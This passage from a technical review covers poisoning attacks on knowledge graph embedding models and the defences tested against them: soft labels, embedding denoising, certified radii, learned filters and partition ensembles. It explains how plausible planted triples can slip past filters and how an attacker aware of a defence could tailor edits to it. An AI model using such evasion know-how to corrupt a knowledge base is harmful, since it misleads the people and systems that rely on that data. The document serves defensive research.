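One likely reason is that these attacks added triples. Many test facts in WN18 have an inverse or mirrored triple in the training data, and adding triples doesn't remove that evidence. YAGO3-10 has very few such pairs, so its least certain facts may have much weaker support even though its graph is denser. The number of triples around a fact is therefore an imperfect measure of how well they support it.

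### Embedding size, loss and regularisation

The studies also use embeddings of different sizes, with 50 dimensions in the 2019 study by Zhang and colleagues and mostly 200 in the 2021 papers. The instance-attribution paper used only 100 for TransE on WN18RR because training the larger version took too much time and memory. The clearest evidence that TransE resists deletions comes from this smaller model.

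More dimensions could limit the effect of a false triple, but none of the attack studies varies only the dimension. The cosine between two random directions in k dimensions is typically about 1/√k, or 0.14 with 50 dimensions and 0.07 with 200, so with more dimensions an unrelated triple would push the tail's embedding in a direction that matters less to the target. But learned embeddings aren't random, and an attacker looks for triples that do affect the target.

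Bhardwaj and colleagues came closest to a controlled test of the loss when they trained a DistMult model with the binary loss instead of the softmax loss. Cosine-based deletions hurt this model more than the softmax version on WN18RR, but on FB15k-237 the two scored almost the same, at 0.58 and 0.56. The paper gives no random control for the binary version and reports only one result per setting, so the difference on WN18RR is suggestive at most.

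The loss can also change the calculation for TransE. The inference-pattern paper trained it with the binary loss and a margin of 9. If the margin is added to the score before computing p, as is common, a false triple at a distance of 5 has p = 0.98. A training step then moves the tail by only about 2% of the full step size, compared with almost all of it in the earlier example.

Regularisation differs between models even within one study. In the instance-attribution paper, DistMult and ComplEx had a penalty on the cubes of their embedding values, while TransE had a penalty on the squares. All three also had dropout on their inputs. ConvE had dropout at three stages. Any difference in vulnerability between the models could partly reflect these choices.

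In DistMult, a stronger penalty shortens the embeddings, which should reduce the relative effect of one training step. Halving all the embeddings divides scores by 8, because each score multiplies three of them, but divides z · z′ by 16, because it multiplies four. A push of a given strength then removes half as large a fraction of the target's lead. But shorter embeddings also lower the model's confidence, which can strengthen the push from every triple, so retraining might cancel the benefit. No study varies the penalty alone and repeats the attack.

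### Embedding geometry

DistMult's formula suggests that the angle between z and z′ matters as much as their lengths. If most of these vectors point in similar directions, z · z′ is usually positive, so a random added triple usually raises the target's score instead of lowering it. This would help explain why random additions did so little damage to multiplicative models, but the attack studies don't report the angles.

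Memariani and colleagues found that separation margins were often widely spread in DistMult, ComplEx, Keci and MuRE but stayed close to zero in TransH and RotatE. On FB15k-237, the mean margin was 7.4 for DistMult, 4.6 for TransH and −1.7 for RotatE. This split doesn't match the one between additive and multiplicative models, since MuRE measures distances, as TransH and RotatE do, yet had the largest mean margin, at 10.7.

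Margins can't show which model is safer, because each model has its own scale. Narrow margins did not correspond to larger losses after deletions of 10% of FB15k-237: RotatE's largest loss was 18.0% and DistMult's was 17.1%, while TransH lost only 7.1%. Memariani and colleagues attribute the narrow margins to the scoring functions, not to weaker learning.

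## Defences: soft labels, denoising and filtering of false triples

Since no scoring function protects a model reliably, defenders have tried changing how the model trains or cleaning the graph before training. Soft labels reduce the model's confidence in its training triples, denoising trains it to withstand shifts in its embeddings, and filters remove triples that look false. Researchers have tested these defences mainly against random errors or noise, and rarely against an attacker's edits. Filters can remove planted triples but can't restore deleted ones, and deletions did the most damage in the targeted experiments on WN18RR.

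### Soft labels

The binary loss gives every triple in the graph the label 1, so the model treats a planted triple as being just as certain as a true one. In *Link Prediction Under Non-targeted Attacks*, Memariani, Röder and colleagues (2025) tested whether less extreme labels limit the damage. They compared hard labels with seven softer versions:

- **Label smoothing** replaces 1 with a value such as 0.95, and 0 with a value such as 0.05.
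- **Label relaxation** accepts a range of values. If the model gives a training triple a probability of at least 0.95, for example, the loss is zero. Below that, the loss measures the distance to the nearest acceptable value.
- **Bayesian smoothing and Bayesian relaxation** search for the best amount of softening, using 50 training runs for each model and graph.
- **Adaptive smoothing and adaptive relaxation** change the amount during training. They track the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the labels. They soften the labels more when the model seems to be growing overconfident, and less when it seems to be generalising well. A third adaptive method is called conditional smoothing.

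Suppose an attacker plants the false triple (Karl, owns, Account7). The table shows the loss on this triple early in training, when it scores −2, and later, when it scores 4. The push, which is the label minus the predicted probability, determines how strongly training raises the score. Both soft methods use 0.95.

| Score | Probability | Loss, hard label | Loss, smoothing | Loss, relaxation | Push, hard label | Push, smoothing | Push, relaxation |
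| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 2.03 | 1.83 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0 |

At first, soft labels weaken the upward push on a triple's score by only 6%. The difference is larger later in training, when a hard label keeps raising the score but a soft label pulls it back towards 2.94, where the probability is 0.95. This should stop the model from distorting its embeddings to fit a few hard-to-fit false triples perfectly.

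But soft labels treat true and false triples alike. If an attacker plants evidence for the decoy Bob, both that evidence and the true evidence for Joe get the label 0.95, so the softening does not help the model score Joe above Bob.

The experiments covered DistMult, ComplEx, QMult, RotatE, MuRE and Keci on the same five graphs as the earlier random-perturbation studies, with noise rates from 0 to 64%. At least one soft-label method gave a significantly higher MRR than hard labels in 41 of 48 groups of results (probably one group for each combination of eight noise rates and six models). With seven methods and a threshold of 0.05, about 14 groups would show such a gain by chance, so the benefit is very likely real. Significant gains came from ordinary, adaptive and conditional smoothing and both Bayesian methods, but not from ordinary or adaptive relaxation. Memariani and colleagues recommend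 adaptive smoothing because the Bayesian search takes so much computation.

This count doesn't measure the size of the gains, and it includes results at a noise rate of zero. Label smoothing often improves accuracy on clean data too, and Dettmers and colleagues already used it when they introduced ConvE. To count as a defence, it would have to recover more accuracy as the noise increases. Memariani and colleagues also tested only random noise, leaving systematic errors, such as those that extraction software makes repeatedly, to future work.

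### Training a model to undo noise

In *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising*, Song, Ma and colleagues (2025) add random noise to entity embeddings during training and teach the model to undo it. They scale the noise to the size of the model's embedding values, which varies a lot between models. The training loss becomes

L = L₀ + λ‖n − n̂‖²,

where L₀ is the model's usual loss, λ is a weight, and n is the shift that would undo the noise. The vector n̂ is the gradient of the triple's score with respect to the noisy head embedding, so it points in the direction that makes the triple plausible fastest. If n̂ matches n, following the gradient leads back to the original embedding.

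This works naturally in TransE. In the earlier example, the ideal position for Karl is (1, 3). If noise moves him to (2, 3), the gradient of the target's score is (−1, 0), which points directly back to (1, 3).

In DistMult, the gradient with respect to the head is the product of the relation and tail vectors. For Karl, "affiliated with" and Joe, that is (3·2, 1·1) = (6, 1) wherever the noise has moved Karl, so the gradient carries no information about the noise. Because the noise averages to zero, the model can reduce the extra loss only by making this vector shorter. The same is true of ComplEx and of TuckER, a multiplicative model that shares one table of learned weights across all relations. For these models, the denoising loss is a penalty on how steeply the score depends on the head. This penalty may still help, but it does not teach the model to remove noise.

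### Randomised smoothing and its certificate

Song and colleagues also measure how far an embedding can move before the answer changes. They borrow randomised smoothing from image recognition. For each query, they add random noise with standard deviation σ to the embedding 1,000 times and count how often the model still gives the correct answer. From this count they calculate a value p that the true success rate exceeds with 99.9% confidence. If p is above one half, the certified radius is

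CR = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. If the model is right 900 times, p is about 0.87 and the radius is about 1.1σ. Even a perfect 1,000 gives a radius of only 2.46σ.

The underlying theorem applies to a smoothed model, which answers each query by majority vote over many noisy copies. It guarantees that no shift shorter than the radius changes the winner of that vote. Song and colleagues apply the radius to the ordinary model as well, arguing that the difference between the two becomes negligible at high confidence. This doesn't follow, because 1,000 random draws could all miss a tiny region close to the embedding where the ordinary model fails.

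The table gives results on FB15k-237 under two levels of embedding noise. Queries without a certificate count as zero in the average radius. HousE, which represents relations with reflections, was so insensitive to noise that its two levels are 100 and 150, compared with 2 and 5 for the other models.

| Model | MRR, lower noise | MRR, higher noise | Average radius, in σ | Queries with a certificate |
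| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TransE | 0.262 | 0.133 | 0.321 | 19.4% |
| DistMult | 0.282 | 0.189 | 0.396 | 20.8% |
| ComplEx | 0.281 | 0.161 | 0.367 | 21.0% |
| ConvE | 0.174 | 0.050 | 0.229 | 15.6% |
| TuckER | 0.255 | 0.141 | 0.520 | 25.3% |
| TuckER, denoised | 0.294 | 0.286 | 0.526 | 25.3% |
| HousE | 0.271 | 0.210 | 0.572 | 26.3% |
| HousE, denoised | 0.302 | 0.263 | 0.578 | 26.6% |

Denoising doubled TuckER's MRR at the higher noise level but barely changed its certified radius. The model therefore handled typical noise much better, but the experiment gives almost no evidence that it withstands a larger worst-case shift. Without noise, denoising improved results by only about 0.4%.

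This test did not include denoised versions of DistMult, ComplEx, ConvE or TransE, which appear only in a separate test on compound queries, apparently without added noise. On the one-step queries in that test, denoising raised MRR from 0.271 to 0.279 for DistMult, from 0.201 to 0.204 for ComplEx, from 0.404 to 0.419 for ConvE and from 0.342 to 0.346 for TransE.

### Why the certificate doesn't cover changed triples

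In the abstract of their conference version, Song, Ma and colleagues (2026) list noisy triples and adversarial manipulation among the possible causes of shifts in the embeddings. But the preprint's experiments add noise directly to a trained model's embeddings instead of changing triples and retraining.

A certified radius could protect against poisoning only with a limit on how far one changed triple can move the embeddings. No such limit is known for these models, and the distance between embeddings from two training runs is a poor measure of change anyway. In the DistMult example, Karl = (1, 2), affiliated with = (3, 1) and Joe = (2, 1), and the triple scores 8. Another training run could easily swap the two numbers in every vector, giving Karl = (2, 1), affiliated with = (1, 3) and Joe = (1, 2). The score would still be 2·1·1 + 1·3·2 = 8, and every prediction would be the same, but Karl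 would have moved by 1.41.

A poisoned triple can also change the answer while Karl's embedding stays within its certified radius. The certificate holds only if everything except the query's embedding stays fixed, but retraining also moves the embeddings of the relation and all the candidate answers, and in ConvE it changes the filters and the matrix W. A certificate of 1σ for Karl therefore does not guarantee that the answer would stay the same after even one planted triple.

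ConvE was the most sensitive of these models to embedding noise, but it resisted some planted triples slightly better than DistMult, which also suggests that the two kinds of robustness are different.

### Filtering with reinforcement learning

The simplest filtering method is to train a model on the suspect graph, remove the lowest-scoring triples and retrain. *Towards Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2021; not the team behind the 2019 attack) compares this method with a filter that learns which triples to keep.

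The learned filter has a separate agent for each relation. The agent goes through the relation's triples in random order and decides whether to keep each one. It bases the decision on the embeddings of the relation, the head and the tail, and on the average embeddings of the heads and tails it has already kept. The model then trains on the kept triples, and the agent receives the reward

R = average score of the kept triples + α · (share of triples kept).

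Without the second term, the agents kept only a few high-scoring triples and discarded most of the true ones. The agents and the model take turns training for 15 rounds. In the multi-task version, agents for similar relations, such as "produced by" and "executive produced by", share some parameters.

To make the errors harder to spot, the researchers replaced the head or tail of a true triple with an entity that already appears in that position with the same relation, so a false nationality, for example, is still a country. They added these false triples to the graph without removing the true ones. The table gives MRR on the test set, with the multi-task filter on FB15k-237 and the single-task filter on WN18RR, where it worked better.

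| Benchmark | False triples added | Model | No filter | Score filter | Learned filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FB15k-237 | 10% | TransE | 0.221 | 0.224 | 0.231 |
| FB15k-237 | 10% | DistMult | 0.202 | 0.202 | 0.214 |
| FB15k-237 | 10% | ConvE | 0.242 | 0.244 | 0.258 |
| FB15k-237 | 40% | TransE | 0.192 | 0.195 | 0.226 |
| FB15k-237 | 40% | DistMult | 0.175 | 0.181 | 0.201 |
| FB15k-237 | 40% | ConvE | 0.212 | 0.219 | 0.244 |
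| WN18RR | 10% | TransE | 0.219 | 0.221 | 0.231 |
| WN18RR | 10% | DistMult | 0.411 | 0.414 | 0.422 |
| WN18RR | 10% | ConvE | 0.419 | 0.421 | 0.431 |
| WN18RR | 40% | TransE | 0.179 | 0.183 | 0.199 |
| WN18RR | 40% | DistMult | 0.371 | 0.379 | 0.404 |
| WN18RR | 40% | ConvE | 0.375 | 0.383 | 0.401 |

On FB15k-237 with 40% false triples, the learned filter brought all three models back to about the accuracy they had with 10% false triples and no filter. The main results do not include the same models on a clean graph, so it is hard to judge how much accuracy was still lost.

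The score filter hardly helped, even though the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best results. When they made it remove as many triples as the learned filter, TransE's result on the 40% version of FB15k-237 was 0.192, the same as with no filter. A model trained on false triples has already learned to score many of them highly, so its scores are a poor way to identify them.

The results also depended on trusted data, because Zhang and colleagues tuned the filters on a validation set free of false triples. Someone defending a real graph would need a similar set of facts that an attacker couldn't have edited.

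### Is random noise a fair test?

Random noise is an easier test for a defence than an attack, because an attacker chooses edits for their effect and can also choose ones that look true. In *When Confidence Turns Against You*, Memariani and colleagues assume the attacker makes only a few edits, so that fact-checking or noise-detection software would be unlikely to notice them, but they don't run any such software.

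A plausible false triple could get through the learned filter because keeping it can increase the reward. Suppose a relation in TransE has three true triples that each score −1, and α is 0.05. If a random false triple scores −3, keeping all four gives a reward of −1.5 + 0.05 = −1.45, while dropping the false one gives −1 + 0.0375 = −0.96, so the agent learns to drop it. But if an attacker plants a false triple that scores −0.8 instead, keeping all four gives −0.95 + 0.05 = −0.90, which is higher than the −0.96 from dropping it.

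Some existing attacks would produce such triples without trying. When the symmetry attack uses the false answer ranked just below the target, DistMult gives the added triple the same score as that decoy, which is almost as high as the true fact's. A score filter would have trouble removing one without the other. CRIAGE's more absurd additions, such as a football club that plays for a person, would be much easier to catch. (CRIAGE can also search for errors, but its test used random ones.)

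#### Evidence from deliberately adulterated graphs

The best evidence on plausible false triples comes from AURA, a method that lets a company add false facts to its own graph so that a stolen copy gives wrong answers (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026, *Making Theft Useless*). The company can identify the false facts with a secret key, but a thief has to find them without it, like someone trying to clean a poisoned graph.

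AURA uses link prediction models to create plausible false links between real entities, and language models to invent new entities that fit their surroundings. It then keeps the false facts that most change a language model's answers. In MetaQA, a graph for answering questions about films, Wang and colleagues planted 252,145 false triples and tried several ways to find them:

| Detector | What it examines | False triples caught |
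| --- | --- | --- |
| ODDBALL | unusual graph structure, such as the number of links | 4.1% |
| Node2Vec | whether the linked entities fit together | 3.3% |
| SEKA | both structure and meaning | 5.5% |
| TransE | the triple's score | 19.8% |

TransE removed the most false triples, but 80.2% of them, about 202,000, survived. Wang and colleagues had trained it on the original clean graph, an advantage that no real thief or defender would have. Of the answers that a language model had previously got right, the false triples spoiled 94.7% before filtering and 82.3% afterwards.

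When AURA made its false triples with only link prediction or only language models, instead of mixing the two kinds, the retention rate fell as low as 60.2% under the stronger filters.

These figures are not a direct estimate for poisoning attacks. AURA's false triples mislead a language model that reads them, and the study didn't measure whether they damage an embedding model. It is also unclear how TransE scored the invented entities, since a model trained on the clean graph has no embeddings for them. The filtering result gives only the share of false triples removed, not the share of true triples lost.

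#### The cost of removing true triples

The share of true triples that a filter wrongly removes can matter more than the share of false ones it catches. If an attacker plants 100 false triples in WN18RR, a filter that catches 20% of them and wrongly removes 5% of the true ones deletes 20 false triples and 4,342 true ones. In the untargeted experiments, deleting a random 10% of this graph lowered DistMult's MRR from 0.393 to 0.355, so such a filter could easily do more harm than the attack.

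Filtering by score may be especially risky on sparse graphs such as WN18RR, where corrupting triples with low to middling scores often did the most damage. A filter that removes the lowest-scoring triples could remove some of those triples. Similarly, the strictest filter in the study of false medical abstracts discarded many real links.

Having to make plausible edits restricts some attackers. Since the high-margin additions in *Mind The Margins* did little damage to overall accuracy, a filter might force an untargeted attacker to use weaker edits. This is less reassuring for targeted attacks, because a decoy has to outrank only one true answer.

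### Adversarial methods built for accuracy

Two older methods have "adversarial" in their titles but address a different problem. *Adversarial Sets for Regularising Neural Link Predictors* (Minervini, Demeester and colleagues, 2017) starts from user-supplied logical rules such as "if x is a hypernym of y, then y is a hyponym of x". During training, an adversary searches for made-up embeddings on which the model breaks these rules most badly, and an extra loss penalises the violations. The method aims to make the model's predictions more accurate by making them consistent with the rules.

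*KBGAN* (Cai and Wang, 2018) uses one embedding model to choose harder negatives for another. For (Karl, owns, Account42), a random negative might be (Karl, owns, Joe), which is so obviously false that the model learns little from it. KBGAN would tend to choose something like (Karl, owns, Account7).

In both methods, the adversary is part of the training procedure and the triples in the graph still count as true, so neither helps the model detect a planted triple. Both could even strengthen an attack. A rule that a relation is symmetric would strengthen a symmetry attack, because the model would be trained to infer the decoy from the planted triple. KBGAN favours plausible negatives, so it could choose a true fact that an attacker has deleted, and training would then lower that fact's score further. These are predictions, since none of the attack studies discussed here trained its models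 with either method, and there seems to be no published test of either against poisoned triples.

### Ensembles and certificates for training triples

An ensemble combines the rankings of several models, so it helps most when an attack that works on one model fails on the others. However, when Betz and colleagues used the same deletions against DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE on WN18RR, all three fell below an MRR of 0.3. Averaging their scores would probably not have protected the predictions. TransE depends less on single triples on that dataset, but its accuracy on the full test set is less than half of DistMult's, so giving it enough weight to matter would make the ensemble less accurate.

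Combining several runs of one model should at least make its predictions more stable. On FB15k-237, this could considerably reduce the measured drop in performance, since much of that drop comes from variation between training runs. An evaluation would have to compare the attacked ensemble with an ensemble retrained on the clean graph to distinguish resistance to the attack from more stable rankings.

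A different kind of ensemble can guarantee a limit on the effect of changed training triples, which the certificate from randomised smoothing does not. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2021), developed for image classifiers, splits the training examples into separate parts, trains one model on each and takes a majority vote. Adding or deleting an example changes only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If five models all answer "Joe", an attacker who adds or deletes two triples can switch at most two votes, so Joe still wins by at least 3 to 2.

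This defence would have a severe drawback on a knowledge graph. The average entity in WN18RR appears in about four training triples, so with five parts it would appear less than once in each, and many entities would be missing from most parts. FB15k-237 would be less affected, since its average entity would appear seven to eight times per part. The guarantee would also be small, because every change to the graph counts towards its limit. Two edits would reach that limit even if the attacker meant them for different targets.

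The partition method also couldn't protect the facts that were easiest to attack. If a prediction depends on one mirrored triple, only one of the five models is trained on that triple, and the other four are likely to predict something else, so the vote can't certify the correct answer. If an attacker deletes the only triple that supports a fact, no method that relies on the graph alone can guarantee the right prediction. Certificates are therefore realistic only for facts with several independent kinds of support.

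### Attackers who know the defence

No published work seems to test soft labels, embedding denoising or the learned filter against an attacker who knows the defender uses them. The closest is the test of Scorpius, the system that plants false medical abstracts, because it favours plausible links and so accounts for a filter that removes implausible ones. Only the strictest version of that filter made the attack much less effective.

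A similar test would be easy to run on the learned filter. An attacker with the training graph could train a copy of the filter, discard the candidate triples it rejects, and use the budget on the most damaging of the rest. For soft labels, the attacker could choose edits using a substitute model trained with the same labels. In both cases, it would be useful to compare the damage with that done by an attacker who has the same budget but ignores the defence. If the informed attacker does much more damage, results from random noise overstate the protection.
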